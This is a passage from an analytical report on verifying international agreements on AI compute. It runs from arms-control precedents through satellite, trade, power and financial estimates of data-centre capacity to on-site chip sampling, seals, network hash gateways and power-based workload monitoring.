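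Iraq's complaint about spies had earlier been partly a cover. For years after the Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme, which came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. The complaint was accurate both then and later, so outsiders could not tell from its accuracy whether Iraq also had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the security risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. This claim is too strong, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. A government with that plan has a reason to dislike permanent inspections even if the inspectors are honest.

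A better test is to address the stated complaint and see whether the state then accepts verification. The historical cases give only partial results:

| State and complaint | What changed | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq: inspectors were spies | UN employees were to replace most borrowed staff | Continued to refuse inspectors in 2000 |
| North Korea: only the North would be inspected | Nothing | Left the 2008 talks without a written protocol |
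| China: test ban inspections would be too easy to start | The United States accepted a 30-vote requirement | Signed the treaty but has not ratified it |
| Russia: its inspectors could not reach American sites | Russia said the barriers remained | Suspended New START in February 2023 |

Iraq's case comes closest to supporting the sceptics, because Iraq dismissed a reform that addressed its main public complaint. But the reform left the risk to the palaces in place, and Iraq had a separate grievance about sanctions. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Iraq wanted sanctions eased before inspectors returned, whereas the Security Council offered to suspend them in exchange for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same dispute in 1946 over which side should act first. Iraq's rejection of the reform shows that staffing was not its only concern, but its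 complaint about staffing may still have been sincere.

China's case is the best evidence against the sceptics. When China complained about inspections, it made a specific demand, a two-thirds vote, and settled for slightly less. It has not ratified the treaty, but that is little evidence of a problem with the inspection rules, since the United States has not ratified it either. North Korea's case does not test the sceptics' view, because nobody offered it inspections in South Korea.

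Russia's demands grew broader over time. In August 2022 it complained about flights, visas and payments, practical problems that could be solved. When it suspended the treaty six months later, it also objected to admitting American inspectors while NATO countries sought Russia's defeat. In February 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that a new dialogue on nuclear weapons would require a fundamental change in American policy towards Russia.

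Travel was therefore probably only part of Russia's reason for refusing, although a sincere government might also have raised its demands as the war got worse. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, so it seems to have objected more to inspections than to the limits themselves. This is consistent with both a real grievance and a wish to be watched less closely.

A government facing a complaint of bias can ask its rival to write down what change would satisfy it, which takes little effort. A state with a real grievance gains from being specific, while one looking for an excuse has to invent a new complaint after each concession, and other governments can see it doing so. The answer will not prove anything about hidden weapons, but it helps show whether further negotiation over inspections is worthwhile.

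### Equal quotas and random choice

Giving each party the same number of visits is the simplest remedy for one-sided inspection, but it leaves coverage unequal when one party has more facilities. The INF Treaty covered 133 Soviet facilities and 31 American ones, some in allied countries, and at first each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year. That was about 0.15 visits per Soviet facility and 0.65 per American one. To equalize coverage, the treaty would have had to limit Soviet inspectors to about five visits a year.

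Equal coverage and equal numbers of visits can both look biased. The state with more sites can object that equal coverage would bring it more visits than its rival, and the state with fewer sites can object that equal numbers would expose a larger share of its sites. Two countries with different numbers of AI data centres would have the same argument. Equal numbers are easier to defend in public because visits can be compared without first agreeing on what counts as a site.

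A quota also needs protection against the problem Russia described, so the agreement could guarantee flights, visas and payments for inspectors even under sanctions. A treaty between two states might require promises from the countries inspectors travel through, since those countries issue the transit visas. The parties could test these arrangements with a practice trip before the limits take effect.

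An agreement could also link the two quotas, so that neither side can get more than one or two visits ahead. This would prevent a lasting advantage, but it would also let each state stop the other's inspections by making none of its own. The link should therefore apply only when the host or its allies prevented a visit, and somebody has to judge whether they did. New START had a joint commission for disputes, but a body in which each side has a veto cannot settle a disagreement that one side wants to prolong.

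Random selection addresses a different suspicion, that inspectors choose sites for their intelligence value. Sohn's zonal scheme of the early 1960s used a lottery partly for this reason. The two sides do not have to trust each other to hold a fair draw. Suppose there are ten sites, numbered 0 to 9. Each side seals a digit in an envelope, and they open both envelopes together, add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. If the digits are 7 and 8, the sum is 15 and inspectors visit site 5. As long as one side picks its digit at random and in secret, every site is equally likely, whatever the other side picks.

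But a lottery doesn't use evidence about which site is in violation. If one of 50 sites is in violation, a random visit has a 2% chance of finding it. If intelligence indicates a 40% chance that a particular site is the one in violation, a visit there is 20 times as likely to succeed. An agreement can have most routine visits chosen at random and reserve a few for sites that a party selects. The host then knows that most visits are not part of an espionage plan, and the inspecting side can still follow up a serious suspicion.

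### Equipment and images that both sides can check

The hidden antennas in Iraq show why a host may distrust a device its adversary built. American technicians installed and operated the equipment, and neither Iraq nor UNSCOM's chairman knew everything it did. If both sides had designed it together, each could have known what every part was for.

The 1988 nuclear test measurements are a good precedent for joint design. They helped the United States and the Soviet Union resolve their dispute over how geology affected estimates of explosive yield. Egel and Vaynman cite the measurements to argue that states can change their views on how much information they need, and they recommend developing verification technology with other countries and international bodies.

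The host also needs to know that the device it receives matches the design. One way to check is to let it take some units apart. If the supplier delivers ten supposedly identical units but has secretly modified two, a host that dismantles five at random has about a 78% chance of finding at least one modified unit. The supplier needs to seal and watch the other five until installation so that the host can't alter them. The method works well for a simple camera, but it is less reassuring for a device whose behaviour depends on software the owner can update later.

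Anyone can examine commercial satellite images, which partly answers the complaint that only a few powerful states have evidence. Non-governmental analysts found China's new missile silos in such images in 2021, and any government that doubted the finding could look at the same places. Commercial images cannot show everything that a military satellite can, and an accused state might still distrust a company based in a rival's territory. Buying images from companies in several countries would help reduce that distrust.

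States can also draw different conclusions from the same data, as the dispute between the United States and China over the 2020 tremors at Lop Nor showed. The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what counts as a suspicious image or reading. They are more likely to agree on a neutral standard before they know whom it will incriminate.

### International inspectors

States have chosen different kinds of inspector for agreements of different sizes. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They distinguished inspectors whom the parties send themselves from institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation:

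| Finding | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms with institutional inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses against interfering with NTM | 10 | 0 |
| Clauses against concealment | 7 | 0 |

In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did.

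Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons for using an international body in a large agreement. It avoids an unmanageable number of mutual inspections, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. The first reason alone could explain most of the use of international bodies in large agreements, even if no government thought them neutral. Two states need only two inspection arrangements, one in each direction, whereas 100 states inspecting one another would need 9,900.

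The difference in remote monitoring also has more than one possible explanation. A permanent organisation can maintain cameras and sensors for decades, which is difficult for a team that visits a few times a year. But the superpowers, which signed many of the bilateral treaties, had their own satellites and less need for shared equipment. Institutional inspectors and remote monitoring occur together in the data, but this does not establish whether one leads to the other.

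The dataset is also small. It has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% of the bilateral ones is at most four. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so they are not independent examples. More importantly, the dataset contains only agreements that states accepted. To find out whether neutral inspectors make acceptance more likely, researchers would also need data on failed negotiations, including the kind of inspector proposed in each.

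An international body reduces perceived bias only if both sides believe it is neutral. Egel and Vaynman write that every party must trust it both to detect violations and to keep secrets. These requirements conflict when the body hires staff. The people best able to find a hidden weapons programme have often worked on one for their own government, and another government may distrust them for that reason.

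An inspectorate that depends on one government for equipment, intelligence or specialists cannot guarantee its own neutrality, even if its leaders are honest, as UNSCOM's may have been. Ekeus and Butler, who led UNSCOM, both denied knowing about the hidden antennas and worried that the accusations would harm future arms control. To be credible, an inspectorate needs its own budget and technicians, and several sources of information that it can compare.

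Employing its own experts would be expensive for an AI inspectorate. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspectorate that could not match the engineers' salaries might have to borrow experts from governments or from the companies it inspects. Like UNSCOM, it would then depend on people whose employers had an interest in the result.

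## Remote checks on AI compute

States can learn a good deal about each other's AI computing without sending inspectors or installing anything. A government studying a rival would probably start with the number of chips in the country, then look for the buildings that hold them, estimate each building's capacity and try to find out what the chips were doing. The early steps need little or no consent and avoid many disputes over who inspects whom, but the last is much harder to do from outside.

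### Chip production and trade records

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so production and trade records give a rough total of a country's AI compute. In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated China's total at about 2.7 million **H100-equivalents** in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak speed. The estimate adds up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and the computing that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

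The next day ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on how much computing China's AI services need. A colleague of Zakaria's calculated that chatbots, recommendation systems and other services use about 237,000 H100-equivalents around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training raised this to about 558,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million.

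The two totals agree closely, but the second depends heavily on that 20%. The analyst considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 5.6 million (at 10%) and 1.9 million (at 30%).

Trade records miss smuggled chips and chips in another country that a company uses over the internet. They can also fail to identify the real buyer. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes how an examination of Huawei's finished AI chips found parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Sanctions barred Huawei from buying these parts, and a different company had ordered them.

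Wasil and colleagues would treat a surge of chip imports far beyond the needs of declared sites as a sign of a violation. Stockpiling before new export controls, or buying for resale, would produce the same surge. Public tenders can help explain some purchases. China Telecom recently invited bids for about 5,248 AI servers. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued in *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* that such notices make the country's AI infrastructure "far from opaque". A tender shows what a company plans to buy, but not whether the servers arrived or where they went.

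### Dating construction at Ajman

Satellites can find some of the buildings that hold the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how much an analyst could learn from ordinary photographic images of two large sites. One was a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each.

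The analyst compared Khazna's announcements with images from Google Earth and from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is enough to show cleared ground, but identifying equipment takes a resolution of about 50 centimetres. Recent commercial images at that resolution cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

| Date | Khazna's account | What the images showed |
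|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No announcement yet | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 2024 | Work had begun | A perimeter and disturbed ground |
| April 2025 | The steel structures were complete | Foundations still unfinished |
| August 2025 | Within the original start-up window of July to September | Steelwork nearing completion, with bare foundations at the eastern end |

The April image predates the press release by 18 days, but the August image shows that the steel could not have been complete in between. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". By April the company had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

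The images could date each stage of construction to within a few weeks or months. They could not show what equipment Khazna would install, although images taken before the roof goes on may reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold. A government that expects to verify a limit on data centres therefore has a reason to collect images before the roof hides the floor plan.

Finding an unknown site is harder than following a known one. From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, and a nearby substation may serve something else. The Federation of American Scientists considers photographic images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, though analysts can succeed if they know roughly where to look. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, and found the buildings by comparing them with an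 Amazon site in Indiana.

### Cooling and power equipment at Colossus

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. The same equipment indicates how much power the site can use. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site's cooling limits how many chips it can keep running.

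The Federation of American Scientists' second case was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. It was already running, so the analyst used an October 2025 image to identify equipment instead of construction stages. The image showed three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW, and the third was about the same size as the second. The analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. The analyst could not have made this inference without the utility's published figures.

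The Colossus site also shows how images can check a legal limit. Aerial photography in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI's permits covered 15. The October satellite image showed 12. This limit was unusually easy to verify because turbines stand outdoors and permits cover a specific number of them.

Epoch AI's estimate of the site's power from its cooling towers and chillers was much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Analysts can count the fans in an image but cannot tell how fast they turn.

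Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that can house tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside. But Epoch AI's model gave 210.5 MW of cooling for a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

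The method can also expose exaggeration. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2, a newer site, had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI replied that the cooling equipment working there could support only about 350 MW, according to the Ukrainian technology website ITC.ua. A party to an agreement would be more likely to understate its capacity, in which case the monitor has to consider equipment that doesn't appear in the image.

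### From site power to a chip count

Colossus is a useful example for converting power into chips because xAI's own number is public. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the site's total power by its peak **power usage effectiveness** (PUE), the ratio of total power to the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. For a 300 MW site, this leaves 214 MW at a ratio of 1.4, or 250 MW at 1.2.
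2. Work out the power each chip needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Processors, memory and networking add to this, and Epoch AI's default is to multiply by 1.74, which gives about 1.22 kilowatts per chip.
3. Divide the first result by the second. This gives 176,000 chips at the higher ratio and 205,000 at the lower one.

The published number is 200,000 chips. This is a lenient test, since the 300 MW figure was also published, and Epoch AI derived the factor of 1.74 from a newer Nvidia server. If analysts had only the range of 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment, the same steps would give between 117,000 and 342,000 chips.

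Epoch AI has since refined its model and now expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 214 MW, that means roughly 126,000 to 246,000 H100s.

The type of chip adds a separate uncertainty. If the same 214 MW supplied Nvidia's later GB200 servers, in which each chip draws about 1,200 watts, or 2.09 kilowatts with the overhead, the site would hold only about 103,000 chips. But each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the site's capacity would be 257,000 H100-equivalents instead of 176,000. An analyst who knew the power exactly but assumed the chips were H100s would underestimate that capacity by almost a third.

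### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied these methods to a Chinese site with much less public documentation, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) concluded that the northern buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips and left them out. A count based on floor area would have included them, so judging a building by size alone can easily raise a false alarm.

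Four buildings remained, with enough cooling for an estimated 286 MW of computing equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two other checks on this estimate, the substation's capacity of 304 MW and the backup generators' capacity of 230 MW.

Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the blades move between the slightly different moments at which the satellite records each colour. By August 2026 three buildings seemed to be operating. The fourth looked complete but had shown no sign of operation.

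The next step relied mostly on information from the ground. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are in use, so the researchers reduced their estimate of the buildings' capacity accordingly, to 170 MW for the three active buildings. They then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and estimated that the buildings hold 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the same as at Colossus, where 200,000 chips share 300 MW.

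Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed, so Horinger's total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) gives Epoch AI's early November figure for Colossus 2 as about 1.11 million, so Horinger is about 7% as large.

Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a factor of four. The top of that range is only about 13% of the estimate for Colossus 2, so there is little doubt that Colossus 2 is larger. The evidence would be far less useful for an agreement that capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the central estimate is below the cap but the range extends well above it. The occupancy rate alone could put the site over the cap. If Huawei had filled every rack in the three buildings, the central estimate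 would rise to about 107,000.

### Electricity use

Electricity records show how much power a site actually uses, rather than how much its equipment could use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could obtain grid data through espionage or measure activity on the grid, then estimate the number of operations from the energy used. They expect these coarse measurements to detect only large violations.

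Ordinary variation in a data centre's power use can hide a training run from remote checks. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For a 300 MW site, that range spans 60 MW. A training run on 5,000 of the site's 200,000 chips would need only about 7.5 MW, yet at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip it would reach 10^25 operations in about 58 days.

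Grid records can omit much of a site's supply because some data centres generate their own electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, which was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and data centres that do no AI work cause false alarms because they also use a lot of electricity.

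Thermal images might substitute for electricity records. Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images were particularly promising for finding concealed sites. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be sharp enough to show useful details of buildings, but its study did not test thermal images, so their value for this purpose is still mostly a prediction.

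### Financial records

Large data centres are expensive enough to leave financial traces. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and $6.4 billion for the active part of Horinger. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, and that governments compare these reports with customs data.

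Remote checks on AI compute work best where companies have to publish accounts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) points out that the largest tenant of China's data centres does not file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

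Spending is also a poor guide to what exists at a given moment. A company may pay for chips long before it installs them, or borrow for a project it later delays. Financial records are therefore more useful for directing satellites towards a site than for estimating its capacity.

### Whistleblowers and other insiders

An employee may know what a data centre is doing, which none of the previous methods can establish. Wasil and colleagues recommend giving whistleblowers rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report. Their precedent is the American programme for securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties and in one case paid three people a total of $83 million.

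Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because a violation may involve only a few people, who may be loyal. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 39% for a team of 50 and 99% for a team of 500. But loyalty and fear are rarely independent among colleagues. For example, a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too.

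Insiders can be wrong or dishonest, and outsiders often cannot check their claims. For instance, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished building a 1 GW data centre and switched on part of it. That would be several times the capacity of Horinger, which Cottier and Bye thought was probably among the largest sites in China. The two accounts may be compatible, since most of Z.ai's site was perhaps not yet running. Satellite images could test the report by showing whether a building of that size exists.

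### What the chips are doing

Remote evidence can suggest that a large cluster exists and is running. Its main limit, except when it comes from insiders, is that it cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because both activities use the same buildings, chips and cooling. For example, moving fans at Horinger show only that something inside is producing heat.

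A forbidden training run does not need a whole site. Epoch AI notes that a data centre can handle many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs a month as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A single run of that size would use about 4% of the site's monthly computing capacity, and the site would look the same from orbit during the run as it does during other work.

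Outsiders may not know which company to question about a data center. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus site and its competitor Anthropic as the user. Companies often keep such arrangements secret, so a government that identified a suspicious building might question the wrong company.

States could limit things that satellites can count, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launchers in 1972. A cap on the power of each data centre would be much easier to check from outside than a cap on training runs. But it would also restrict chips that serve customers, and it would allow more computation with each generation of more efficient chips.

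### Smaller and distributed clusters

The Federation of American Scientists studied sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones often occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings. Whether this size limit matters depends on the compute threshold. The 5,000 chips that could reach 10^25 operations in 58 days need about 7.5 MW, far below the limit. Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time would take 50,000 chips and about 75 MW, a size that analysts can often recognise.

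A developer can also spread its chips over several sites. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips under one operator as a large cluster even if the chips are in many locations, but no single image would show such a cluster. Chip records are more useful because they do not depend on where the chips are, but they are not precise enough to rule out such a cluster. Even if the estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents in China were accurate to within 10%, the error could be as large as 270,000, enough for 54 clusters of 5,000 H100s.

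Public databases leave larger gaps. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), included only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Both projects used mainly public information, and Epoch AI concentrated on the largest sites. Intelligence agencies presumably know about more sites, but outsiders can't tell how many more.

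### Two assessments of remote checks

Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, before either satellite study, and were fairly optimistic about these measures. Baker and colleagues were more cautious a year later:

| Measure | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Can detect large sites, especially with infrared | A less robust supplement |
| Customs and financial data | Can reveal unusual purchases and shipments | Not among their six main layers |
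| Electricity use | Detects large violations | A main layer only with sensors inside the data centre |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal what outside observation misses | A main layer, but of unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | The category that contains all of the above | A main layer, but of unclear effectiveness |

The two papers disagree less than the table suggests, because they set different standards. Wasil and colleagues asked whether a method could help detect an unauthorised data centre or training run, and they expected several imperfect methods to cover each other's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues require a main layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, including how known data centres use their chips, against a state determined to cheat. Satellite images cannot meet Baker and colleagues' standard at any resolution.

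The evidence from Ajman, Colossus and Horinger supports both assessments. Analysts followed construction, identified equipment and ranked two sites by size with reasonable confidence. But they already knew where all three sites were, and none of the operators was trying to hide.

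## Access inside AI data centres

Because satellites cannot show what chips are calculating, a verifier also needs people or equipment inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual AI chip.) Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include monitoring devices installed outside the chips. Only three would re-run some of the operator's declared work to check it.

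These measures have a natural order. Inspectors would first check the building against its plans, then count and identify the chips and seal or film the equipment. Next they would install monitors on the network or the power supply. Until these steps were complete, no one could reliably check samples of the work the operator says the chips have done.

### Checking the building and its chips

The closest existing practice comes from American export controls on AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how inspectors could confirm that exported chips are still where they should be, and suggest that the same methods could later serve an international agreement. Before an inspection, the operator would provide an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the building or its racks, and records of the chips' arrival, and would name the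 staff who will accompany the inspectors.

Under an AI agreement, inspectors would need to compare the plan with the building, because a network monitor is useful only if all the data entering or leaving the chips passes through it. They would have to trace the cables and look for rooms or connections that are missing from the plan.

Inspectors would then check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory. But a label does not prove there is a working chip behind it. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the alleged scheme included staging non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, for an inspection. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore confirm the identity of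 the people they meet, test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering.

They also need a reliable record of what should be there. American export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are at a site today. Under an international agreement, the operator would have to give that figure in its first declaration, and the first visit would be a baseline inspection to check it.

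*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. If a share *p* of the chips is missing or misdeclared, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing or misdeclared. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a correctly declared chip. The chance that all 300 checks do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one problem. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing or misdeclared, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

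| Share missing or misdeclared | Chips, out of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | About 60 |
| 1% | 1,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the total. Three hundred checks would detect a missing 1% just as well at a site with a million chips, but that 1% would be 10,000 chips. Negotiators should therefore decide how many missing chips would matter before they choose a percentage. A cluster of 5,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about 58 days. At a site with 100,000 chips, that cluster would be 5% of the total, so about 60 checks would probably reveal its absence. In a national inventory of 2.7 million chips, it would be less than 0.2%, so inspectors would need about 1,600 checks spread across the country.

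These figures assume that every check is accurate. If inspectors recognised only half of the replicas they examined, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300. A sample drawn from the inventory can reveal missing chips but not extra ones. To find extra chips, inspectors would also have to choose racks at random and check that everything in them is in the inventory. Neither sample would reveal a building that the operator had not declared.

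Honest operators make record-keeping mistakes, especially when they replace failed equipment. If 0.5% of an honest operator's records were wrong, 300 checks would find at least one error 78% of the time. A single discrepancy is therefore a reason to check more chips, but not to accuse the operator of cheating.

### Seals and cameras

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors set up security cameras so that their chip count stays valid after the visit. The cameras are mainly meant to ensure that declared chips do not leave the data centre.

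The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, produced a more demanding plan in June 2026. The working paper, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that the two sides are hostile states with the world's best hackers. The verification equipment has to fit existing data centres, use parts already on the market and preferably cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors.

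Under this plan, cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch the perimeter, the monitoring devices' cables, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Inspectors would examine seals and other components at random. Cankaya treats seals as only one layer of protection, because neither side can know everything the other can do to them.

Some checks could continue between visits without a camera. Avellar and Grunewald describe timing a chip's reply to a server at a known location, which puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. An inspecting authority could also ask an operator at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip. Live video tours are cheaper than visits, but an operator could stage them or generate the footage with AI.

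### Network monitors

Cameras can show that chips have stayed in place, but not what they are doing. One way to learn more is to record the data that enters and leaves the cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would do this without showing the data to the other side:

1. All traffic between the chips and the outside world passes through the gateway.
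2. The gateway calculates a **hash** of each piece of data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, and from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data.
3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so it can confirm that nothing else has left.
4. The operator keeps the original data.
5. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a confidential check.

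The operator commits to a complete record before it knows which part the verifier will choose to check. The same principle deterred false entries in the New START database. The arithmetic is the same as for counting chips. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The gateway is meant to make it very hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building unnoticed, so the design assumes that guards or sensors would rule out any other route. The gateway would not stop the chips from doing such work. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but no working device, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

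### Power monitors

A chip's electricity use follows a different pattern when the chip is training a model than when it is running one to answer questions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

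That software learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the chip's supply current while it does only what the operator has declared, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. On one H200, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

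That false-alarm rate is good for one chip but would be unworkable at the scale of a data centre, because 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The chip was also idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, so the test gives little evidence of how often a busy chip would cause false alarms. And an alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may be a harmless program that somebody forgot to list. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an enquiry but does not establish a violation.

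A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs when thousands of chips train a model together. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator was not trying to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. However, they tested it only on simulated power readings, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set it off.

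Power readings are much worse at showing how much work the chips have done, because the energy needed for each operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format.) With the strictest additional conditions, including re-running the declared work, the amount that could be hidden fell to about 6%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still equal the capacity of about 6,000 chips. Power meters are therefore most useful when combined with checks on the work itself.

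### The visit that has to come first

Before any of these monitors can start reporting, somebody has to visit the site to connect them and confirm that they match the agreed design and that there is no other route out of the building.

Kimpson's method needs more than one visit. The verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's own chips while the operator can't run anything else. Otherwise the monitor may learn to treat forbidden work as normal and fail to flag it. In the experiment, a monitor based on a short recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends recording over several sessions.

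The recording also has to cover every type of permitted work. When it left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all of the time the chip was idle. An operator that introduces a new service would need another recording, and inspectors would have to test the monitor periodically with work they know to be training. The order is therefore a visit, a period of remote monitoring and then further visits, for as long as the agreement lasts.

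Installing the monitors may also take longer than planned, as it did with the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk, so the parties would need a simpler way to verify compliance until the monitors are ready.

### Physical access in place of new technology

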